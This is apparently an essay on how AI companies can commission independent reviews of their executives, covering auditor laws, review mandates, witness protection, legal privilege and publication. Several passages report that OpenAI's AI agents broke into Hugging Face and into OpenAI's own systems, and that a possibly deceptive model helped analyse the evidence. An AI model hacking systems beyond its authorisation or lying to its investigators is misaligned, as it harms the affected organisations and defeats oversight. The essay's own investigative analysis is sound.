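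Under California's SB 813, the state will decide which auditors qualify, but nobody has to hire one. The final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". A company may choose which of these organisations assesses it and pay market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation, for instance over a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report. These organisations assess the risks of AI systems, and the law gives them no role in investigating executives.

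From 2029, California's AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell or carry out audits of the internal controls that AI systems need to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not check their own work or take on a client if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This relationship test is broader than the Illinois rule and could cover an auditor's dependence on an investor. Companies may still pay their auditors, and the law has no rule on who chooses them.

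Before legislators passed AB 1405, they weakened its rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars an individual auditor from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so the auditor can start working for the client as soon as the audit ends.

AB 1405 also has a fair removal procedure, but it only covers removal from the state's registry. Before removing an auditor, the agency must explain why in writing and give the auditor time to fix or contest the problem. A client that fires its auditor in the middle of an audit doesn't have to do either.

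### The White House accord and the evaluator pledges

The White House accord of September 2026 is vaguer. One of its four commitments is for each company to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but no law enforces them. A company that chooses its own partner can presumably also drop it, and neither account suggests that the auditor would examine an executive's conduct.

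Earlier that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would do the same and called "employee-like access" for them "a great idea". Both pledges are voluntary, so the companies presumably choose the evaluators and agree on any payment.

Embedded evaluators study safety, but they could see more of an executive's conduct than a yearly auditor would. Because they work alongside staff, they might notice that a chief executive had described a safety test to the board more favourably than the results justified. It would then matter a great deal whether they could tell the directors without losing access to the company.

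Two days after Greg Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI, the company fired three safety researchers, Koch reports. One of them had been a contact for outside evaluators who were investigating how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But a company can make an evaluator's job harder by removing the people who talk to the evaluator, and a rule on dismissing reviewers would not cover that.

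### Finding people who are qualified

One objection to outside reviewers is that they don't understand the business. Galeotti concedes that a monitor "may not always be fully attuned to the company's business operations", and he wants the company to be able to explain why a recommendation is unnecessary without looking uncooperative. A company under governance review could do the same, as long as the reviewer makes the final decision on the findings.

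Most governance reviews need less technical knowledge than the objection suggests. A lawyer with access to the emails can investigate whether Altman told his directors that he owned the startup fund. If the dispute is about a safety test, the lawyers can hire scientists, as Mark Filip did at Stanford. Illinois allows a similar division of labour in its audits. The auditor needs experience of employing or contracting with people who know frontier AI safety, so an accounting firm could qualify.

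The shortage of qualified people is more serious among technical auditors. A California Chamber of Commerce representative told legislators considering AB 1405 that the bill was "premature" because no objective standards existed for judging AI auditors, according to a hearing summary on the website Citizen Portal. A supporter answered that business could not work without audited accounts and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. Both could be right, since standards may take years to develop and a registry is one way to start.

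Nearly everyone who knows how a frontier AI company works has worked for one, invested in one or received money from one. A rule against any such tie would leave reviewers who know very little about these companies. AB 1405 instead bars an audit firm from assigning anyone who worked for the client on the subject of the audit in the past 12 months. People who left earlier are still eligible, unless another tie rules them out.

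A governance review can be stricter because it can separate the people who judge from the people who advise. The lawyers who decide what an executive did should have no significant ties to the executive or the company. A former employee can explain how safety approvals work without having any say in the findings, and the committee can disclose that person's past.

### How it could have worked in November 2023

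The last objection is that a company in crisis has no time for this. Choosing a monitor can be slow, since the Criminal Division aims to finish within 60 business days of the settlement. If OpenAI had taken that long from 21 November 2023, when Altman was negotiating his return, the selection would have lasted until about 20 February, whereas WilmerHale's whole review was over by 8 March.

Much of that time goes on 20-day waiting periods and approvals within the Justice Department, which a company doesn't need. OpenAI also had more time than the five-day crisis suggests. The two sides had to settle Altman's return quickly, but the special committee didn't hire WilmerHale until 8 December. That left 12 business days, enough for a shortlist, strikes and an outside decision. The timetable below is hypothetical.

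| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 21 November | The deal for Altman's return names a retired judge, acceptable to both sides, who will choose the law firm |
| 22 to 27 November | The new board and the departing directors each propose three firms |
| 28 to 30 November | The firms disclose their ties to OpenAI, Altman, his companies, the departing directors, Microsoft and Thrive |
| Friday 1 December | Each side strikes one of the other's firms, and Altman may send the judge written objections |
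| 4 and 5 December | The judge interviews the four remaining firms |
| Wednesday 6 December | The judge chooses one and records why |
| 7 and 8 December | The committee signs the engagement letter, and OpenAI deposits the budget |

During the crisis, the two sides would have needed to agree on only one person. If they couldn't, each could have picked a judge and let those two choose a third. Altman had already agreed to an inquiry, so it would have been awkward for him to object to a neutral person choosing the investigators. He could still have objected, and the old board might have given way because most of the staff supported him.

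The judge would have received lists from both sides, which would have avoided the main weakness of the Justice Department's procedure. The departing directors could have proposed firms they expected to be hard on Altman, and the new board could have proposed gentler ones.

Conflict checks are the step most likely to cause delay. If four of the six firms had turned out to do a lot of work for Microsoft, the judge would have needed more names. That might have delayed the choice by a week, which is not much in a review that took three months.

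WilmerHale might well have been chosen under this procedure too. OpenAI could then have told its staff who had chosen the firm, which other firms the judge had considered and what ties WilmerHale had disclosed. But Taylor and Summers would still have received the findings and voted on Altman's future, and the judge would have had no say in that.

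## How should the scope be set, and who may change it?

Even a well-chosen reviewer can only answer the questions in the mandate, the document that sets the scope of a review and the rules for running it. Whoever writes those questions can often determine the result before the review begins, so a committee that doesn't include the executive should write the mandate. The reviewer should be able to widen it to related matters, and nobody should be able to narrow it without giving written reasons.

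### One allegation, three mandates

Suppose a chief executive told his board in March that a new AI model had passed its safety review. The evening before, the head of safety had emailed him that two of the five tests were unfinished. He says he hadn't read the email when he spoke, but he never corrected the statement. The company released the model in April. The model passed the last two tests and harmed nobody. Two directors remember earlier statements of his that also turned out to be wrong, one about an investment he held and one about a contract.

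The board could ask whether the executive committed a crime. The reviewer would then look for proof that he meant to deceive, and the earlier statements would matter only if they helped show intent. Since nobody can prove when he read the email, the answer is probably no.

If the board asks whether it was justified in dismissing an executive for misreporting tests, the reviewer will also read his contract and check how the company treated other people who did the same. The reviewer may conclude that the board could dismiss him but didn't have to, which is in effect what WilmerHale said about Altman.

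The board could also ask whether it can rely on what the executive says. The reviewer would then focus on his earlier statements and ask senior staff whether they have learned to double-check him. His intent would matter less, because a careless executive leaves the board as badly informed as a dishonest one. The board probably can't rely on what he says, at least until the directors get test results directly from the people who run the tests.

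| Question in the mandate | Evidence that matters most | Likely answer | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did he commit a crime? | Proof that he knew the statement was false | No | "Chief executive cleared" |
| Was dismissal justified? | His contract, company policy, similar cases | The board could dismiss him or keep him | "Board backs chief executive" |
| Can the board rely on him? | Earlier statements, how he corrects mistakes | Not without other sources | "Review faults chief executive" |

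All three answers can be true at once, so a board that wants a reassuring headline can hire a strict law firm and ask it only the first question.

The third question is the most useful to a board but also the easiest to abuse. Anyone who has run a company for years has told the directors something that turned out to be wrong, and hostile directors could collect such mistakes until they look like a pattern. It would be fairer to limit the question to what the executive told the board about a few named subjects, and to count accurate statements as well as mistakes.

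Whichever question the board prefers, the mandate should first require the reviewer to establish what the executive told the directors, what he knew at the time and when he corrected his account. The directors can then apply all three tests to the same findings.

### What else the mandate should settle

A pattern can look like a single incident if the review covers too short a period. If the executive in the example made his three statements in 2023, 2024 and 2026, reviewers who look only at events since January 2026 will find only one. The period should start before the earliest statement in the complaint and run until the review begins, so that it includes his reaction to the accusation.

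The list of people to interview should be open-ended. It needs to include former employees and the directors, who may remember being told something that the minutes leave out. The reviewer should record who refused to talk.

The mandate should also extend beyond company email to any device or account the executive used for company business, including personal phones. Altman, for example, negotiated the membership of OpenAI's new board by text message. To protect the executive's privacy, an outside technician can copy the phone, search it for agreed names and dates, and give the reviewer only the matching messages.

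Disappearing messages need their own rule because the app deletes them after a set time. On the first day, the committee should order everyone involved to turn off automatic deletion. The reviewer can then ask who used it before and whether the other person in the chat kept a copy. Many people use the setting for ordinary security reasons, so earlier use proves little, but leaving it on after the order is much more suspicious.

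The standard of judgement is how sure the reviewer must be before calling something a fact. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that the executive had read the email before he spoke. A reviewer using "more likely than not", the standard in most civil cases, will find that he had read it, but one using "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard in criminal trials, will not. The second reviewer could accurately write "we did not find that he had read the email", but most readers would take that to mean he hadn't. The reviewer should therefore say which allegations were disproved and which merely fell short of the standard.

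A deadline keeps a review from dragging on while the company lacks direction, but it also gives the company a reason to delay handing over evidence. If the company provides phone data three weeks late, the deadline should be extended by three weeks.

### Changing the scope

The committee should write the mandate before it consults the executive. He knows where the awkward documents are, and he can suggest limits that sound sensible, such as leaving out an old dispute or not interviewing a busy team. Directors who have no draft of their own may accept these limits without noticing what they exclude. The committee should also send the order to preserve documents before he learns the details of the complaint.

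After that, he should be able to comment in writing. He may know that the complaint confuses two meetings, or that a witness who supports him isn't on the list. The committee can easily accept comments like these because they add evidence. It should be much warier of a request to leave something out, and keep the first draft so that later readers can see what changed.

Reviewers also find things nobody expected. Markel and Fedner's rule against looking for other wrongdoing without the committee's permission limits the cost and protects the executive from an open-ended search, but it also lets the committee avoid investigating new problems. A compromise is to let the reviewer pursue anything that bears on the original questions and require the committee to decide on anything else in writing within a few days, giving reasons if it refuses.

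Narrowing a review halfway through is more dangerous because by then people may know what the reviewer is about to find. Any such change should require the consent of the reviewer or of the outsider who chose the reviewer. But none of this helps if the reviewer accepts crippling limits at the start, as Enron's first law firm did.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how such terms work in practice, although it studied the behaviour of AI agents and was not a governance review. OpenAI let outside researchers examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood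 Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and took part on a contract with METR.

On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July. It gave reasons for both dates, but agents had behaved in related ways during training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

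The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its own investigation and planned repairs were any good. That left out the part most relevant to its executives. According to the letter from House Democrats that Constantin covered, which cites The New York Times, two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. None of the seven questions covered what executives knew or how they responded.

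The researchers had much better access to the agents' records. They read unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own staff. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's requirements for a thorough investigation include running every model involved and searching the training data.

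OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. When they pointed out the gaps, it invited them back twice, for six days in total, and shared a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues report that both return visits led them to expand and revise their findings significantly. OpenAI deserves credit for widening the evidence when the reviewers asked. But they had no right to the extra days, and a company that disliked the first draft could have ended their access after the first visit.

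OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers could state at the top whether OpenAI had made any important redactions that weren't acknowledged in the text, and they wrote that it had not. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the researchers made corrections and changed the emphasis and tone. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

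The researchers acknowledged that they had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and that these agents made mistakes. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers did not notice it lying but could not rule that out.

They also admitted worrying that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and said this had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting. They stand by their conclusions, but unpaid reviewers evidently feel the same pressure as a law firm that hopes for more work from boards.

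A commenter on the version posted on the forum LessWrong called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since no law required it to give anyone access, but it is fairer as an argument for such a law.

### What the executive is owed

Before the reviewer reaches any finding, the executive should get written notice of the allegations, with enough detail to answer them. For example, the notice should say "On 12 March you told the directors that the model had passed its safety review" rather than "You misled the board", which is too vague. The executive should also have their own lawyer.

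The executive then needs a proper hearing, in which the reviewer shows him the main documents and asks for his explanation. The reviewer should also interview witnesses he suggests. OpenAI's old board gave Altman no chance to respond before dismissing him, which made the decision harder to defend even for people who shared its concerns. A hearing also makes the findings more accurate, because the executive may be the only person who knows, for example, that he phoned a director the same evening to correct something he had said.

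Finally, the executive should see the proposed findings against him and have a week or so to correct the facts. The reviewer decides which corrections to accept and keeps the executive's comments with the findings. The two should not negotiate over wording. OpenAI commented on tone and emphasis, which an executive under review should not be allowed to do.

The committee has to wait until the documents are safe before it notifies the executive, and the notice doesn't have to name witnesses. If the details would identify a witness anyway, for example because only two people were in the room, the committee should warn that witness before it puts the allegation to the executive.

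### Protecting witnesses

Employees need a way to reach the reviewer without going through the company's email, its lawyers or their managers. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that staff had no confidential way to give information to the investigators in the 2023–24 review of Altman. If so, they could have interviewed dozens of people without hearing from the employees who were most afraid to speak.

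A witness can be confidential without being anonymous. The reviewer usually needs to know who the witness is, to judge how they know what they claim and to ask follow-up questions, but the company doesn't. Because the committee can normally waive the privilege, it should promise at the start not to pass on a witness's name unless the witness agrees or the law requires it.

Former employees may also have signed non-disparagement terms, which forbid them to criticise the company. Transformer reported that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he gave up his OpenAI shares to stay free to criticise OpenAI. The company should release current and former staff, in writing, from any non-disparagement or confidentiality terms that would restrict what they tell the reviewer.

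The law may not otherwise protect employees who talk to reviewers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, as saying that California law protects employees who report wrongdoing to the government or inside their own company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. An interview with a committee's law firm might count as internal, but a conversation with a group like METR probably would not.

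Bullock adds that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside groups. But a company that has invited a reviewer in can promise not to punish staff for talking to that reviewer, without giving them a general right to share its secrets.

That promise needs someone outside management to enforce it, such as the person who selected the reviewer. For a year after the review, the company could be required to give this person its reasons before dismissing or demoting a witness. The person could then delay the decision for two weeks and ask for the evidence. Companies will object that a careless or dishonest employee could become a witness just to protect their job. But the rule shouldn't prevent a justified dismissal, and the company could still cut off the employee's access to sensitive systems immediately while keeping them on full pay.

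### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at the start of October 2026, just after signing the White House accord and about five weeks after METR's report. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

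The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI's security team then asked the three to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on the app Signal. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies it, and the three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

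OpenAI first said that the three researchers had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that on 9 October its research leaders added that the inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. The leaders insisted that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that the company also cited a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

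The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only orally, without dates or examples, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

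On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise of embedded outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. They said OpenAI had been writing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. They had also heard rumours of an allegation at board level about a shared memo, but say nobody ever put the allegation to them.

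The public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed them because of the METR investigation. A leak of the company's designs would have led to an inquiry anyway, and OpenAI may know things about former employees that it can't publish. But Korbak directly connects his dismissal to his contact with METR, and OpenAI has published no evidence of a different reason.

The process is easier to judge. If the researchers' account is right, they never got written allegations and had no chance to answer one of the claims circulating about them. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, points out that OpenAI did not say whether it had told them about the further breach of trust. A chief executive under review would expect much better treatment, and a junior researcher has at least as good a claim to it. If OpenAI can ask researchers to unlock their phones over a leak, a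 board can ask the same of a chief executive accused of misleading the directors.

Korbak's dismissal could deter future witnesses, whatever OpenAI's motives were. He told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable, since staff can't tell which contacts got him fired. If the terms with METR had listed in writing the approved apps and the topics staff could discuss, Korbak would have known what was allowed, and OpenAI could have cited the rule he broke.

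On 29 October the House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. Instead, on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce), according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, another post on Mowshowitz's blog. But all three researchers objected that the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. METR will study bad behaviour by the model in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The post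 argues that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Apollo's terms include a useful limit on redactions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. That restriction may be tolerable for a technical assessment, where Apollo can often run its own tests. It would be a serious problem in a governance review, because when a chief executive has misled an employee in a private conversation, the employee's account may be the only evidence.

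## What should be written down and published?

A reviewer should put its findings of fact in writing, keep its legal advice in a separate document, and give the findings to every director who has no conflict of interest. The company should publish either those findings or a summary that the reviewer has certified as fair. OpenAI published only its committee's summary of the findings, and people involved in the review say nobody wrote them up as a report. Companies have understandable reasons for keeping findings oral, but doing so gives them less legal protection than one might expect.

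### Why lawyers advise against a report

A report on a chief executive collects the dates, documents and witnesses that someone suing the company would otherwise have to find. If it concludes that he misled investors, an investor who lost money will quote it in court.

Publishing the report creates more problems. The executive can sue for defamation over an accusation that turns out to be false. A well-known executive would have to prove that the company knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, but less prominent people in the report may not have to prove as much. Witnesses may have spoken only because the reviewer promised to keep their names confidential. The company may also have signed a severance agreement that limits what it can say about a departing executive, who could sue if it says more.

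The company can deal with most of these problems by editing the public version. Concerns about lawsuits are harder to address, because a court may order a company to hand over a report it never published. This depends largely on whether legal privilege protects the report.

### What privilege covers

In January 1976 accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary of the drug company Upjohn had paid government officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, sent a confidential questionnaire to managers abroad. He and outside lawyers then interviewed these managers and about 33 other people. Upjohn told the SEC about some of the payments but refused to give the US tax authority, the IRS, the questionnaires and interview notes.

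An appeals court limited attorney-client privilege to the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice. It feared that a broader privilege would encourage top managers to ignore unpleasant facts and would create a "zone of silence" around the company. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (Rehnquist, 1981), the Supreme Court rejected that limit because lower-level employees often have the information a company's lawyers need. It added in a footnote that investigations would lose "depth and quality" without the privilege.

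But the privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts. The IRS could not make a manager repeat what he had told Thomas, but it could ask him whether he had paid an official. Rehnquist therefore thought the government was no worse off than if the interviews had never happened. Upjohn had given the IRS a list of the people interviewed, and agents had already questioned about 25 of them.

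That answer suits a tax authority, which can question people under oath, but it is a poor one for OpenAI's staff, who can't question Altman or the former directors that way and depend on what the company chooses to publish.

People still misread the distinction between facts and communications, according to McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025). In a Colorado case, a former deputy sheriff relied on that distinction to seek the notes of a county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. A litigant can ask witnesses for the facts, but that doesn't entitle her to the lawyer's notes of what they said.

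A second rule, the work-product doctrine, protects documents that lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. It is strongest for documents that reveal the lawyers' thinking, such as interview notes.

A company can usually claim attorney-client privilege over an internal investigation even if it had reasons to investigate besides getting legal advice. Harry Barko accused his former employer, the defence contractor Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR), of inflating costs and taking kickbacks in wartime Iraq. He sought the records of KBR's internal investigation, and a trial judge ruled in his favour because regulations and company policy would have required the investigation anyway. An appeals court reversed that decision in June 2014. WilmerHale's *DC Circuit Issues Major Ruling Affirming Broad Applicability of Attorney-Client Privilege* quotes the court's test that legal advice need only be "one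 of the significant purposes" of an investigation. WilmerHale, which later reviewed Altman's conduct, had filed a brief supporting KBR on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups.

A board can therefore commission a review partly to reassure staff and still keep it confidential. A written report from the lawyers to the committee normally has the same protection as an oral briefing, because both are communications between lawyers and their client.

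### How companies lose it

A company can waive its protection by sharing the material with outsiders, even orally. The law firm Morgan Lewis investigated accounting errors at General Cable, a manufacturer. In October 2013, the firm's lawyers gave the SEC "oral downloads" of 12 witness interviews, according to Cohen & Gresser's *Mom (as Always) Was Right*. The SEC later sued former employees, who demanded Morgan Lewis's interview notes in *SEC v. Herrera*.

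Morgan Lewis objected that it had only talked to the SEC. In December 2017, Magistrate Judge Jonathan Goodman was "not convinced" that this differed meaningfully from handing over the notes, according to Paul, Weiss' *Recent Decision Finds Waiver Based on Oral Downloads to the SEC*. He ordered the firm to produce its memoranda and the notes they were based on.

His ruling still let the firm withhold its notes of interviews it had not described to the SEC, according to Law360's *Florida Waiver Ruling Reinforces Substance Over Form*. Sharing memoranda with General Cable's auditor did not waive protection, nor did giving the SEC a slide presentation that contained only facts.

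*Preserving Privilege in Government Investigations in Light of SEC v. Herrera* (Johnson, McGuire and daCunha, 2018) advises companies to give regulators facts or high-level conclusions instead of accounts of individual interviews. All three authors worked at WilmerHale. OpenAI's summary fits that advice because it gives broad conclusions and no witness accounts, but there is no evidence that the advice shaped it. OpenAI could have published much more and still followed the advice, because the facts themselves are not privileged.

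The case most like OpenAI's is that of Baylor University in Texas, which hired the law firm Pepper Hamilton to investigate how it had handled reports of sexual assault. The firm briefed the university's regents orally, according to Presnell on Privileges' *Sweeping Privilege Loss* (2017). In May 2016 Baylor published a 13-page summary of the findings and a separate list of recommendations, as the court recorded in *Doe 1 et al v. Baylor University*. Former students sued the next month and asked for the records behind the summary.

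In 2017 the court ruled that Baylor had waived privilege over the information it had given Pepper Hamilton, because it had published these documents. The law firm's own notes and memoranda stayed protected at first. But Baylor then repeatedly used the investigation to argue in court that it had not been indifferent to the assaults (McGuireWoods, 2025). In June 2020 the court ordered Baylor to produce the firm's work too (Presnell on Privileges, *Major Decision*, 2020).

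An oral briefing and a short public summary therefore did not keep Baylor's records confidential. We can't predict from one Texas trial court's ruling how a California court would treat OpenAI's summary, but the ruling makes this approach look less safe.

KBR won a second appeal. It had told the trial court that it reports wrongdoing when it has reasonable grounds, that it had investigated Barko's allegations, and that it had then reported nothing. The trial judge treated this as a claim that the investigation had found nothing wrong, and ordered KBR to produce the records. Wilkins (2015) disagreed in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root*, because KBR had not directly made that claim or asked the court for anything based on it. He also repeated an older warning that companies may withhold material if they identify it, but can lose the privilege through "a pretense of unconditional disclosure".

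That gives a company a legal as well as an ethical reason to admit that a summary is incomplete and to list what it has left out.

### Is it safer to leave the findings unwritten?

The best argument for an oral briefing is that legal privilege sometimes fails. A finished report would then do more damage than the lawyers' notes, because in a report the lawyers have already organised the evidence and drawn conclusions from it. Reports also leak, and directors can ask questions more easily when a lawyer briefs them in person.

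Even without a final report, a review creates plenty of documents, because lawyers who interview dozens of people normally take notes and email each other. In the Baylor case, Pepper Hamilton's decision to give its findings orally led to a second dispute, over whether it had also written a report. Fifteen plaintiffs believed it had, which the firm denied. The judge thought that the firm's emails and billing entries "strongly indicate" that a report existed, according to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm threatened with sanctions for alleged discovery foot-dragging in Baylor litigation*. *Judge sanctions BigLaw firm for missing deadline to turn over discovery materials*, also in ABA Journal, reports that one of the firm's lawyers replied that the references to a report meant "internal attorney work product".

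An oral briefing becomes less useful to a board as the directors who heard it leave. Taylor and Summers reportedly received WilmerHale's findings, and Summers left OpenAI's board in November 2025. If nobody else on the board heard the briefings, the other directors now depend on Taylor's memory and couldn't easily check whether a new complaint about Altman resembled the old ones.

An attorney general could question Altman and the former directors about what happened, but attorney-client privilege would normally cover what WilmerHale told the committee. Investors have even less power to get answers.

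The missing report also means few people can check OpenAI's summary. Taylor, Summers and the WilmerHale lawyers know whether it matches the briefings, but the lawyers can't normally contradict their client in public.

Writing a report also makes the reviewer more careful. A lawyer can say in conversation that the executive "seems to have known" about a problem, but has to give the date and cite the email in a report, and may discover while writing it that the evidence is weaker than it seemed.

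An unnamed person close to the OpenAI inquiry told reporters that the decision not to write a report rested partly on advice from Taylor's and Summers's personal lawyers. Directors are entitled to their own lawyers, but those lawyers' job is to protect their clients, not OpenAI, its staff or the public. If the account is right, someone without a personal interest should have decided whether to write a report.

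### Five ways to publish something

A company can choose between full publication and silence in several ways.

| Form | What outsiders learn | Main risk to the company | How it can fail outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual report, separate from legal advice | What happened and the evidence for it | Plaintiffs or the executive may use it in court | Awkward facts may end up only in the legal advice |
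| Redacted public version | Most of the facts, and where text is missing | Readers may still identify witnesses | The company may black out embarrassing passages |
| Full report lodged with a regulator or attorney general | Only that an official has it | Sharing it may waive privilege | The official may do nothing |
| Company summary that the reviewer certifies | The conclusions, with the reviewer's word that they are accurate | Publication may waive privilege, as at Baylor | The certificate may ignore omissions |
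| Reviewer's right to object to a misleading summary | Nothing unless the reviewer objects | A public dispute with its own reviewer | A reviewer who wants more work may stay silent |

In the earlier invented example, a chief executive told his board that a model had passed its safety review when two of the five tests were unfinished. A factual report would state what he told the directors, when he received the email about the tests, and that he never corrected himself. A separate memo would contain advice to the board on whether he had broken his contract and who might sue.

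The lawyers need to plan that separation from the start. Wilkins found that the investigator's summaries in KBR's files mixed employees' statements with the investigator's own impressions, which made the facts hard to extract later. It helps to organise the report by event instead of by witness, and to rely on emails and minutes where possible. The published reports on Apollo and Stanford show that organisations can survive disclosing this much. The report on Enron was also published, but Enron was already bankrupt.

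If the report is published with redactions, the reviewer or another outsider should approve each cut and mark it with a reason, such as "identifies a witness" or "trade secret".

Giving the report to an official protects witnesses better than publishing it. But a company that shares interview summaries with a regulator risks waiving legal protection for them, as happened in *Herrera*. It could share only the factual report instead. Johnson and colleagues also suggest agreeing beforehand that sharing material will not waive protection, though they warn that a judge in another case may not honour the agreement.

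The reviewer should certify both that the company's summary is accurate and that it leaves out no finding that would change a reasonable reader's opinion. Suppose the company in the example announces, "The review found no evidence that the model harmed anyone and concluded that the chief executive's conduct did not require his dismissal." Both statements are true, so a reviewer could certify them as accurate, but readers would not learn that the chief executive had misinformed the board.

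An honest company gives up almost nothing by granting the reviewer a right to object. The engagement letter has to include this right, because lawyers normally owe their client confidentiality. The company also has to announce it, or outsiders will not know what the reviewer's silence means. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood's researchers had a narrower right that covered only unacknowledged redactions.

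At a minimum, a review should produce a written factual report for the directors without conflicts of interest and a certified summary for the public, and the reviewer should have the right to object if the company later misrepresents the findings. OpenAI could also file the factual report with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who already supervise its nonprofit. Publishing the full report would be better when the allegations are already public and the evidence is mostly documents.

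### What to announce at the start

A company can publish quite a lot before the reviewer has interviewed anyone. Once the committee has secured the documents and notified the executive, it can usually announce:

- who chose the reviewer, and who else was a candidate for the job if those firms agree
- whom the selectors consulted, including the executive, and whether he proposed or opposed anyone
- the reviewer's ties to the company, the executive and their main investors
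- the mandate, with any details that would identify a witness removed
- the fee arrangement, including who controls the budget and can dismiss the reviewer
- the publication plan, with a date and the grounds for withholding anything

None of this reveals what a witness said or which documents look bad for the executive. It shouldn't endanger privilege either. Wilkins cited an earlier ruling that a company doesn't waive privilege by stating, without details, that its lawyer has examined a matter.

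Sometimes the company should wait to publish. If a complaint is private and may be false, an announcement could ruin the executive's reputation before anyone has looked at the evidence. In that case, the committee can write down and date the same information, then publish it if the matter becomes public. OpenAI had no such reason to wait in December 2023, because its board's dismissal of Altman was already public.

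### Why the promise should come first

Once directors know what the reviewer found, they can choose the form of publication that suits them. Suppose 100 companies commission reviews, of which 60 clear the chief executive and 40 find against him. If the companies decide whether to publish after seeing the findings, perhaps 30 of the 60 with good news publish it, and the other 30 stay silent because their lawyers are cautious. All 40 with bad news also stay silent. Readers should then put the chance that a silent company has bad news at 40 in 70, or 57%, which casts unfair suspicion on the 30 cleared executives while giving the other 40 too much benefit of the doubt.

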